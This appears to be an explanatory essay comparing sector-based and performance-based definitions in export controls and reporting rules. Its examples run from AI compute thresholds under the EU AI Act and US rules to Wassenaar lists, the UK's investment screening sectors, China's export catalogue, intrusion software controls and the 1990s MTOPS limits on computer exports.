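# Defining controlled technology by sector or by performance in export and reporting rules

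## How export and reporting rules decide what they cover

Export controls are laws that let a government stop certain goods, software and technical knowledge from leaving the country. Reporting rules require a company to tell a government about something it makes, sells or does, but usually leave it free to carry on. Governments have applied both to artificial intelligence, covering the chips that train AI models and the models themselves. Each law must define what it covers, and that definition often determines how a product is treated before anyone has assessed how dangerous it is.

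Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, was above the European Union's threshold for training computation but below the American one. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) explains. Llama is therefore presumed to be a model "with systemic risk", and providers of such models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and Llama used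 a little over a third of that. Many other models were also between the two thresholds. Epoch AI's list, last revised around mid-2025, had 33 models above the EU threshold. Of those with a figure, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above the American one.

A third rule left Llama out for a different reason. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods, created a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The control applied only to "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private. Meta had published Llama's weights, so the control would not have covered the model however much compute was used to train it. Publication matters much less under the EU Act, where it relieves a provider of some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic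 risk. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and BIS abandoned the control on weights that May.

### Dual-use items, control lists and licences

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the EU's law, defines dual-use items as goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) traces modern lists back to a scheme by the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted goods into those useful only in war, those useless in war, and those useful in both war and peace. For Grotius, whether a navy could seize goods of the third kind depended on the state of the war, whereas modern controls also apply in peacetime. The EU adopted its first common rules on dual-use exports in 1994 and rewrote them in 2009 and 2021, according to SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

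Read literally, the definition covers lorries, laptops and steel tube, so governments use control lists, which are official lists of items that need an export licence. Most governments keep at least a munitions list for items designed for military use and a dual-use list for other controlled items.

Listing an item does not ban its export. Evans expects authorities to approve most applications, but the system exists so that they can refuse when circumstances change. The EU also grants standing permission for many exports to certain countries, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, without a separate decision on each sale. For other destinations, an exporter may need an individual authorisation, which covers one end-user and lasts up to two years.

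A licence is permission that an exporter must have before shipping goods, whereas under a reporting rule a company must inform the government but doesn't need its approval. Some rules lie between the two. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), two licence exceptions let companies ship certain advanced chips without a licence, one for transactions that required a notification to BIS and one for transactions that did not.

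A badly drawn definition does more harm in a licensing rule than in a reporting rule. If the definition is too broad, a reporting rule makes companies file unnecessary forms, while a licensing rule delays them and may lose them the sale. A definition that is too narrow is also worse in a licensing rule, because the government loses its one chance to stop the shipment.

### What a list entry contains

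BIS regulations divide the US Commerce Control List into ten categories, numbered from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (aerospace and propulsion), and divide each category into the same five groups, lettered A to E. Category 3 is electronics and category 4 is computers. Group A is equipment, group D is software and group E is technology, meaning technical knowledge. Each entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) consists of the category number, the group letter and three digits that identify the entry. The short-lived control on model weights was ECCN 4E091, so BIS classified the weights as technology in the computers category.

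The EU and British lists are structured like the US one, and entry 4A001 appears on all three with much the same wording. It covers electronic computers with particular features, such as a design rated for operation below −45 °C or above 85 °C, or hardening against a stated dose of radiation. A note exempts computers specially designed for civil cars, trains or aircraft. The control unit beside a car engine may well run hotter than 85 °C and so meet the temperature criterion, but the note exempts it. The entry also refers to 4A101, which comes from a separate agreement on missile technology. Some ordinary-looking words are in quotation marks because they are defined elsewhere in the list. An exporter who checks only the numerical thresholds can easily misjudge whether a computer is controlled.

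American entries also state the reason for the control, which helps to determine which destinations need a licence. The stated reason can be wrong even when the rest of the entry is right. ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips, and its paragraph .a covers the most powerful of them, based on total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. For a time, the entry's licence table read "RS applies to the entire entry, except 3A090.a", where RS means regional stability. Read literally, the table exempted the most powerful chips from the regional stability control. BIS (2025) corrected the row to "RS applies to 3A090.a" and noted that another section of the regulations already stated the worldwide licence requirement.

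### Who classifies, and what follows from a mistake

The exporter is the first to decide whether a product is controlled. The American regulations address the exporter as "you" and explain how to work out whether a licence is necessary. This takes judgement, because control lists describe products in their own terms. Evans gives the example of a firm that sells "triple head panoramic driver displays", a phrase that appears on no list. The firm has to decide whether its display is a vehicle component "specially designed or modified for military use", or perhaps military electronic equipment. If it applies for a licence, an official also compares the product with the list, and at the border a customs officer compares the product with the licence.

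An exporter who wrongly treats a listed product as unlisted ships it without a licence and risks a fine or another penalty. One who makes the opposite mistake applies for a licence needlessly. Officials may not see the first mistake because, as Evans remarks, the system relies on companies to apply before they export. EU law obliges exporters to keep detailed records for five years, so an authority can at least check afterwards.

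Reporting rules for AI models depend even more on the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compared compute rules in three jurisdictions and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported themselves. None had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported training runs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that letting companies alone decide whether rules cover them can lead to widespread "null compliance".

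On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand technical documentation, evaluate models and impose fines. Fines for breaking the AI Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and some went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A wrong, incomplete or misleading answer can also lead to a fine. Companies therefore take a greater risk by withholding information, but requesting documents does not give the Office an independent measurement of a training run.

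### The Wassenaar criteria for listing an item

Much of what is on national dual-use lists comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agrees by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items. Its members include the United States, Russia and most of the EU, but not China. The current lists include the changes of December 2025, which may take effect on different dates in different states, according to the group's *Control Lists* page. According to Evans, members copy the lists almost word for word. They may add items but not remove any.

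The criteria for choosing dual-use items go back to 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprints them in a collection of its guidance. The basic condition is that an item must be a "major or key" element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. States should then weigh four further matters:

- whether the item is available outside the member states;
- whether they can control its export effectively;
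- whether they can write a clear and objective specification of it;
- whether another regime, such as those for nuclear or missile technology, already controls it (normally a reason to leave it off, unless extra coverage proves necessary or the two regimes have different aims).

The document doesn't rank or weight these criteria, and some items fit them badly. For example, anyone with enough storage can download published model weights, so the first two criteria both count against listing them, however clearly they could be specified. Chips do better, at least on the second criterion, because they are physical objects.

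The third criterion pushes drafters towards numbers, but Evans doubts that numbers make a list objective. Experts negotiate each definition, and their governments have different security and trade interests. In Evans's view, calling the result "objective" is a way of closing the debate. The doubt seems fair about how states choose a number but has less force against its use, because once they have agreed on 85 °C, an exporter can check a product's data sheet against it.

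### Five ways to define an item

The crudest way to set a rule's scope is to name a field. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act as an example. The proposal applied to those who provide or use "AI systems", so its scope depended on what counts as AI.

A definition by performance covers items with a measured property that reaches a stated number. For example, the EU list describes cameras with a certain kind of detector whose elements respond to wavelengths from 8,000 up to 14,000 nanometres, rather than using the general term "infrared cameras".

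Drafters can also define controlled items by design purpose, as in "electronic equipment specially designed for military use". Under such a rule, one of two identical circuit boards may be controlled and the other not, and the evidence of purpose comes more from their design history than from the boards themselves.

A definition by user or use depends less on what the item is than on who will receive it and what they will use it for. EU law requires an authorisation even for unlisted dual-use items if the exporter's customer intends them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

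Last, a rule can single out one product by name. Evans thought control lists were highly unlikely to do this, because the lists would take effort to maintain and a company could easily rename its goods. The AI Act nonetheless allows something similar, since the Commission can designate an individual model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, although training it took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the automatic threshold.

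Most rules mix these methods. Entry 4A001, for example, combines a design purpose with a temperature criterion and exempts certain civil uses. Training compute measures what went into an AI model, not how well it performs, so the California report counts it as a cost that policymakers use as a proxy for capability or harm. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) lists other quantities that could distinguish models, including benchmark scores, revenue, number of users and number of parameters.

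According to Evans, a broad entry produces more applications and needs more officials to interpret it, while a detailed, "positive" entry makes it clear to exporters what is covered but needs constant revision. Too much detail can even serve as a blueprint for the item. In October 2023, BIS chose positive entries for products containing advanced chips. Its earlier rule covered "any other item" on the list that met the chip thresholds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that phrase with new paragraphs in nine named entries.

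### Five tests for a definition

Schuett derived six requirements for legal definitions from EU and American legal principles and good legislative practice. The California report adds practical points about thresholds. Together, these sources provide most of what is needed to compare definitions, and five tests are enough for the comparison.

A rule is clear if a company can tell whether the rule covers it. Clarity is partly a constitutional matter in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning".

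A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that the rule should cover. A bad measure can cause both errors at once. According to the California report, a rule that identified AI developers by number of employees could miss Anthropic or OpenAI and cover a huge company from another industry that was only trying out AI.

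A definition resists redesign if a company can't escape it by changing a product slightly while keeping the abilities that worried the government. The crudest way to escape is to rename the product. For compute thresholds, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions distillation (training a new model on the outputs of an older one) and training spread across reporting boundaries.

A definition that withstands deliberate evasion can still become outdated. Durability is how long a definition keeps matching its purpose as technology changes, and drift is the growing gap between the two. Schuett advises drafters to use only elements that are unlikely to change in the foreseeable future. This is hard to do with a numerical threshold, which tends to be clear but not durable. The California report recommends that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself, as well as the threshold value.

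How easily a criterion can be verified depends on who is checking and when. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can run evaluations only on a finished model and can observe the effects on society only after release. Outsiders may be able to repeat an evaluation, but checking a compute figure can require monitoring the developer's hardware, and they may be unable to observe the size of the training data.

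## Definitions by sector or field of technology

Sector-based definitions cover an item because of the field or kind of technology it belongs to, so small or slow items are covered as well as powerful ones. Drafters can define the category by industry, technique or function. These definitions rely on facts that a company can usually state without testing its product's performance, such as that it sells translation software.

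A rule that names industries covers companies according to their main business, which can be a poor guide to the technology they own. In October 2018 the US Treasury began a trial of compulsory filings for certain foreign investments in 27 industries, identified by the codes that US agencies use for business statistics. The trial captured 114 transactions before it ended in February 2020, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Later that year Treasury dropped the codes and tied the filings to export control lists.

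A definition can name a product's function, which is what it does, or its technique, which is how it works. "Machine translation" is a function, so it covers a translation program whether the program uses hand-written grammar rules or a neural network. A definition that names the technique "neural network" covers any translation program, weather model or spam filter that uses one.

Real lists mix these forms. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a Commerce Department notice published that November, lists 14 fields that might contain technologies worth controlling and divides artificial intelligence into 11 items. Four are techniques: neural networks, genetic computation, reinforcement learning and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists). Five are functions, such as computer vision and speech processing. The other two, AI cloud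 technologies and AI chipsets, are things developers use to build or run AI.

A definition by function resembles an end-use control, but an exporter can determine a product's function once, from its design, and the answer holds for every customer. Under an end-use control, the exporter has to check the intended use at each sale.

### The argument for naming a field

Supporters of sector-based definitions can argue that a field name should outlast changes in hardware. A neural network remains one whatever chip it runs on, whereas a fixed limit on processing speed covers more products each time chips improve. They can also argue that a field name requires no measurement, so exporters do not have to run benchmarks for officials to check.

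The American lists of important technologies offer a test of the first claim. In August 2026 the White House (2026) published a new list of critical and emerging technologies, again with 14 fields, and with 12 subfields under AI and autonomy. It no longer includes expert systems and genetic algorithms, which were both on the 2018 list. Its additions include foundation models, multi-agent systems and the authentication of autonomous agents. Yet a rule written in 2018 for "neural networks and deep learning" would cover today's language models without amendment. The broad name has lasted better than the detailed ones, but it would also cover the software that sorts photographs on a phone.

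Lists of fields also need regular updates. The White House committee behind the previous edition was supposed to update its subfields at least every two years, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024). The 2026 revision cut the number of fields from 18 to 14, as CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* notes. The list guides research and strategy and does not itself impose licence requirements. Its subfields only illustrate each field and "are not meant to be comprehensive". Illustrative subfields are enough for an agency deciding where to spend research money, but an exporter who risks a penalty needs to know where the field ends.

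The second claim is true but incomplete, because someone still has to decide what belongs to the field. Matheny (2019), writing to the Commerce Department as director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expected that conscientious researchers would respond to the vagueness of "AI" by sharing less than the law allowed, while "the brazen" would use it to avoid complying. Matheny thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, models, weights and datasets that make up AI software, and considered chip-making equipment a better target for controls, partly because it is relatively easy to define.

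Even specialists have to define "AI" before they can discuss it. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* defines it at the outset as artificial neural networks, though the term can cover other approaches. SIPRI's *Regulating Transfers of AI Algorithms, Training Data and Models* finds that how existing multilateral controls apply to these items is open to interpretation, and that many states are unsure how to apply them. A sector-based rule therefore avoids the need for measurement but requires interpretation. If lawyers disagree about whether a statistical forecasting tool is "AI", an official or a court has to decide, whereas laboratories can settle a disagreement about a chip's speed by repeating the test.

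### What followed the American notice of 2018

In section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress had directed the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, but did not define either adjective. In the November notice, BIS requested advice from the public and did not impose any controls. It wanted to identify specific technologies within the notice's 14 fields, and its first question was how to define emerging technology.

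BIS received 246 responses. The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a think tank, objected to the word "emerging" and wanted BIS to leave AI out altogether. It pointed out that companies had used expert systems since at least the 1980s and that research on natural language processing went back to the 1950s. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2019) called on BIS to demonstrate "with specificity" why each technology was essential to national security.

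Christian Troncoso, policy director of the software industry group BSA, accepted that the 14 categories were only a starting point but called them "exceptionally broad". FreightWaves' *BIS urged to ‘narrowly target’ emerging tech* reports his argument that when a general-purpose technology is dangerous only when certain users have it, a list entry will cover too much, and BIS should control the user or the use instead. These commenters had an interest in weak controls, but their complaint about breadth is still valid because the notice did not specify which neural networks mattered.

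By June 2021 BIS had still not produced a final list. Rafaelof found that the first controls labeled "emerging", in June 2020, covered 24 items connected with chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and toxins. These controls came from continuing multilateral talks and had no evident link to the fields in the notice. BIS asked for comments on foundational technologies in August 2020 and received 54, but had published nothing more.

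The delay also affected investment screening, because Treasury had tied its mandatory filings to the Commerce Department's lists. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020. Rafaelof argues that a clear definition of the covered AI technologies would probably have forced investors to report some of those deals. Because nobody could delimit the field, the rules covered too little for some years, rather than too much as commenters had feared.

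In May 2022 BIS stopped distinguishing "emerging" from "foundational" technologies. In *Commerce Control List* (2022), it gave the example of four marine toxins that it proposed to control. The toxins occur in nature, so they hardly count as emerging, but new methods had made them easier to synthesise and purify. A technology can also be established at one company while its competitors are still developing it. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls, and it has since called technologies in both classes "Section 1758 technologies". The preference for narrow drafting has lasted. Cremean (2026) argues in a law review article that any AI export controls must be narrowly written and that regulators must weigh them against competing considerations.

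### The entry on geospatial imagery

The clearest AI control to come out of this period was very narrow. In January 2020 BIS began to require a licence for certain image-analysis software sent anywhere except Canada, under a temporary entry numbered 0D521. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) gives the wording. The software had to be "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network common in image recognition, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds (sets of points that describe a surface). It also had to meet all four of these conditions:

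- it has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to make positive and negative examples;
- it adjusts the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation;
- it trains the network on the examples;
- it uses the trained network to find the objects in images by matching their rotational patterns.

The entry contains no numerical threshold, yet it covers only a small part of what the 2018 notice called computer vision. A sector-based definition can evidently be precise if it describes one kind of program, as this one did. A product missing even one of the four features was outside the entry. For example, a version with typed commands instead of a graphical interface would not have met the first condition, however well it found vehicles.

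The entry's restriction to convolutional networks was another weakness. In October 2020, nine months after the entry took effect, Google researchers published the vision transformer, a network that classifies images without relying on convolution. Software built to train only networks of that type would not have met the entry's description. If BIS had named only the function, finding objects in geospatial images, the entry would have stayed relevant longer, but it would also have covered much ordinary mapping software.

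Entries in this temporary series last one year, and BIS can extend them twice if the United States has proposed the same control to a multilateral group. The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the subject in 2021, according to BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). The second extension ran to 6 January 2023. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as it stood in June 2026, still gives that date as when the software loses its special status unless BIS has moved it to another entry or renewed the control. The supplement shows no later renewal.

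### The British list of 17 sectors

The United Kingdom's National Security and Investment Act 2021 uses definitions by field to regulate company takeovers. An investor who acquires more than a certain share of a company active in one of 17 areas must notify the government and wait for approval. The areas include industries, such as energy, transport and defence, and technologies, such as advanced robotics, quantum technologies, synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. Regulations in force since January 2022 define which activities each area covers.

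The AI schedule first defines artificial intelligence as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, to interpret data in a way meant to approximate cognitive abilities, and to make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. This definition is wide enough to cover a great deal of business software, but the schedule then requires that the company carry out research on AI, or develop or produce goods, software or technology that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; or cyber security. The word "events" is broad, so a retailer that develops its own software to spot fraudulent refunds might be unsure whether it qualifies.

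The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15% more than the year before, and 1,135 of them were mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Defence accounted for 58%. The government imposed conditions or prohibitions on nine acquisitions that year, down from 17, and blocked one of them outright, according to Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026). That is about one intervention for every 147 notifications. This ratio alone doesn't prove that the sectors are too broad, since officials can't tell which deals are harmless until they have seen them, and some buyers may stay away because they expect a refusal.

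The treatment of AI users is better evidence of over-inclusion. As more firms adopted AI tools, more of them could come close to meeting the definition without developing anything sensitive. In July 2025 the UK government proposed to exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes, and to add some developers, such as those who improve the capabilities of AI. The government's reply to the consultation, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), reports that several of the 25 respondents on this schedule still thought the schedule was too broad. Some asked for numerical thresholds for computing power.

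In its March 2026 reply, the government promised further exclusions for licensed third-party systems, for routine business use of AI that is not a consumer product, and for certain modifications and tests that companies make when they deploy a system. The schedule would focus on those who create or modify AI systems. The changes did not include a computing threshold for AI, although the government planned a minimum size for some water companies and had proposed a turnover limit of £5 million for certain communications facilities. Under the existing communications rule, a company might need to know a third party's turnover to work out its own position, and the proposal would also remove that problem.

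Respondents asked the government to leave mature technology out of the semiconductor schedule. The government declined, replying that the schedule was "intentionally broad" because chips have both civil and military uses, other critical technologies depend on them, and narrower wording would leave gaps.

The revision may not change the total number of notifications much. The government's estimate ranged from about 35 more a year to 10 fewer, according to Taylor Wessing (2026), while the actual number had just risen by 181 in a year. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Confirms Changes to NSIA Mandatory Notification Sectors* notes that notifications are predicted to fall for AI and communications but rise for data infrastructure and critical minerals. The changes need secondary legislation, and in August 2026 Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) described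 reforms to the regime as still expected.

### High-risk uses in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act tests general-purpose models by training compute, but its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, does not depend on compute. The list has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It covers a system only if the system performs a function named under one of these areas, such as filtering job applications or assessing a person's creditworthiness, so a hospital's payroll program is outside the list even though health care is an essential service.

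Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on its intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A simple program that ranks job applicants is high-risk if its provider sells it for that purpose, while a far more capable chatbot without such a purpose may not be. A company that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose to ranking applicants becomes the provider under the Act and takes on the provider's duties.

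Some of the listed functions have their own exceptions. Credit scoring is listed, for example, but a system for detecting financial fraud is not high-risk under that heading. A general exception covers systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform a narrow procedural task or improve the result of work a person has already finished. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

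Before putting a listed system on the market, the provider must register itself and the system in an EU database. Much of the database is public, but entries on law enforcement and migration go into a restricted part, and critical infrastructure systems go on national registers. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires a provider to register if it concludes that its system falls under the general exception. This is a sensible safeguard because companies apply the exception themselves, and registration gives authorities a record of borderline cases, although it misses providers that never consider whether the exception applies.

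These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The Commission can add uses to the annex if they pose at least as much risk as the existing ones, but only within its eight areas. Covering a dangerous use outside those areas would require new legislation.

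### China's export catalogue

China has long controlled technology exports through a catalogue organised by industry. Each entry names a technology and lists "control points" that describe which parts of it are controlled. Some technologies are prohibited from export. Others are restricted, meaning the exporter needs official consent before starting substantive negotiations with a foreign buyer and a licence after signing the contract.

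On 28 August 2020 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology revised the catalogue and added several AI functions to its entry on information processing. The additions included speech synthesis, interactive voice interfaces and, in a literal translation, "personalised information push service technology based on data analysis". The last describes recommendation systems, which use records of earlier behaviour to choose what each user sees. The entry does not mention the number of users, the accuracy of the system or the method it uses.

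Earlier that month President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. TikTok's recommendation system was one of its main assets, and ByteDance promised to comply with the revision. The ministries had covered one company's product without naming the company or having to measure anything. They had also covered, at least on paper, the recommendation systems of online shops, news sites and music services. The wording hardly limits officials' discretion over licences, so the effect of this breadth depends on how they use that discretion.

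The same feature makes the entry durable, since a company that rebuilds its recommendation system on new methods still offers personalised recommendations. Later revisions, in December 2023 and July 2025, mattered mainly for other industries, including rare earths and battery materials. The commerce ministry returned to AI in October 2026 with a draft list of 23 technologies, AsiaOne reported.

### Intrusion software, a function with two kinds of user

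In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software". They were responding to reports that companies were selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents. No performance figure separates dangerous products of this kind from harmless ones, so the drafters defined the software by what it does.

To meet the definition, software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change the normal running of a program so that it carried out instructions from outside. Notes excluded some products, including debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and software for locating lost devices.

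The drafters left intrusion software itself off the list because a person whose laptop had been infected might otherwise need a licence to take it abroad. Instead, one set of entries covered systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. Another covered the "technology", or technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software.

Neither part of the definition referred to consent or purpose. A company that a bank hires to test its defences may use tools that do the same things as an attacker's, but with the bank's permission. The entry on technology caused even more concern. Researchers who find a flaw in a product often have to explain it in detail to a manufacturer in another country, and parts of that explanation could count as knowledge for developing intrusion software. The same could apply when international companies shared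 such information among their own offices. The exemption for published information helped little, because responsible researchers keep a flaw confidential until the manufacturer has repaired it.

European governments applied the entries from the end of 2014 without a comparable public dispute. In the United States, BIS proposed its version in May 2015, with a licence requirement for every destination except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, many of them from security companies and researchers who said that the rule would slow the repair of flaws. BIS withdrew the proposal to rewrite it, and in 2016 the American government decided to seek changes to the international text. Also in 2015, HP withdrew from a security research contest in Tokyo because Japan's rules were legally difficult to comply with.

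The milder European experience suggests that the same wording can do less harm where licensing is more flexible. The wording is still faulty, because a researcher who has to rely on an official's good sense doesn't know whether the rule applies.

The members agreed on a rewrite in December 2017. They left the core definition of intrusion software in place and changed the controls around it:

- "command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication", so that software which merely exchanges data with intrusion software was no longer within the entry on that ground;
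- a new note excluded software limited to providing updates that the owner or operator of the system has authorised;
- the controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure, meaning the reporting and analysis of flaws with those responsible for repairing them, or to the exchange of information needed to respond to a security incident.

The second and third changes added the criteria of consent and purpose, which the 2013 text had lacked. They also made classification depend on facts outside the software. A researcher can send a technical description to the manufacturer for repair without a licence, but may need one to sell the same description to a surveillance company. BIS adopted the revised entries, along with a licence exception for cybersecurity exports, in an interim rule of October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. The exception permits most of these exports but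 sets tighter conditions for certain countries and for government customers, so an American exporter must check the recipient as well as the product.

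## Performance thresholds for computers and encryption before AI

The rewritten controls on intrusion software depend partly on purpose and consent, which a product's technical specifications don't show. American officials had earlier controlled computers by performance. From 1991 they gave each machine a single rating and, for many destinations, required a licence above a set limit. The evidence on how those limits worked is unusually good, because a 1997 law required the President to justify each increase to Congress, and Congress's auditors examined the justifications.

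### Composite theoretical performance

The rating was composite theoretical performance (CTP), counted in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter started with the fastest rate at which a processor could in principle complete arithmetic operations. The exporter then multiplied it by a factor for word length, the number of bits in each number that the processor handled:

word-length factor = 1/3 + (bits ÷ 96)

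The word-length factor was 1 for 64-bit operations, two thirds for 32-bit operations and one half for 16-bit operations, so a processor that could complete 1,500 million 32-bit operations a second rated 1,000 MTOPS. For a machine with several processors, the exporter added up their ratings, with discounts that depended on how the processors were connected. *Back to Bits* (2025) treats the factor as one of a series of changing corrections that American export rules have applied to raw operation counts. Total processing performance, the measure for AI chips since 2022, also adjusts for bit length.

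Engineers could calculate CTP from a design without running any software, but it was only a rough guide to real speed. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the rating depended mainly on a processor's clock rate and left out, for example, the time a machine needed to fetch data from memory. Experts from government, industry and universities had found at a December 1997 meeting that the performance of delivered machines could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

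### From 2,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without an individual licence, while tier 4 countries, which Washington considered sponsors of terrorism, could buy almost none. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers in tier 3, or above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers there.

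The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) explains the civilian limit. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on open markets within two years, and they had determined that machines at or above 10,000 MTOPS had a significant number of strategic applications. They therefore set the civilian limit between the machines they expected to lose control of and those they most wanted to control.

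The limits for tier 3 then rose as follows, in MTOPS:

| From | Civilian customers | Military customers | Officials' main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | Expected market availability within two years |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 | Rapid change in computer technology |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Machines up to 6,500 too common to control |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August | Continuing technological advance |
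| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Widespread commercial availability |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Availability, including clusters of personal computers |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Rapid technological advance |

The October 2000 rule (Federal Register, 2000) abolished the separate military limit and described 28,000 MTOPS as "a realistic and enforceable control level". Separate licence requirements still applied to customers involved with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002) set the last limit in the series, 95 times the 1996 military limit.

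Officials based some of these numbers on forecasts of what manufacturers would soon sell. In August 2000, the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO, so one ordinary chip exceeded the 1996 military limit. The industry expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, and officials set the new limit slightly above that rating.

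A number chosen in this way has no fixed connection with danger. GAO testified in 2000 that it could not assess the justification for the 1999 limits, because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials had used. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that, according to Defense Department officials, the market and what the administration believed it could control, rather than military applications, had determined the figure of 190,000.

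### The Power Mac G4

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, on 31 August 1999. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, Steve Jobs, then Apple's interim chief executive, announced that the American government classified it as a supercomputer and banned its export to more than 50 countries. Apple's advertisements added that the government had classified the computer as a weapon, wording that Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* repeats.

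The rules were less strict than Apple suggested. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force since 3 August, required a licence for sales of computers rated above 2,000 MTOPS to military customers in tier 3. For civilian customers, exporters could ship computers rated up to 12,300 MTOPS if they notified the bureau and no department objected within ten days. The bureau had removed the term "supercomputer" from its regulations in 1996, and these computers were on the dual-use list, not the munitions list.

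According to TechJunkie, the Clinton administration had already approved a higher limit before the G4 launched. The notification level was due to rise to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000, after a notice period that Congress required. In the nearly five months between the launch and that date, selling a G4 to a design studio in Israel or India involved government paperwork.

The 2,000 MTOPS threshold had become so outdated that it covered a consumer product, and the way CTP counted operations probably added to the problem. The G4's main new feature was a unit that performed the same operation on several short numbers at once, which is useful for images and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) later concluded that counting short operations could overstate the scientific computing capability of ordinary processors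 by up to a factor of two.

### Clusters of uncontrolled machines

Raising the limits could deal with faster chips, but not with buyers who networked many ordinary computers and divided a calculation among them. Because the controls applied to each machine as the exporter shipped it, a buyer could import a hundred computers below the limit and assemble a system well above it.

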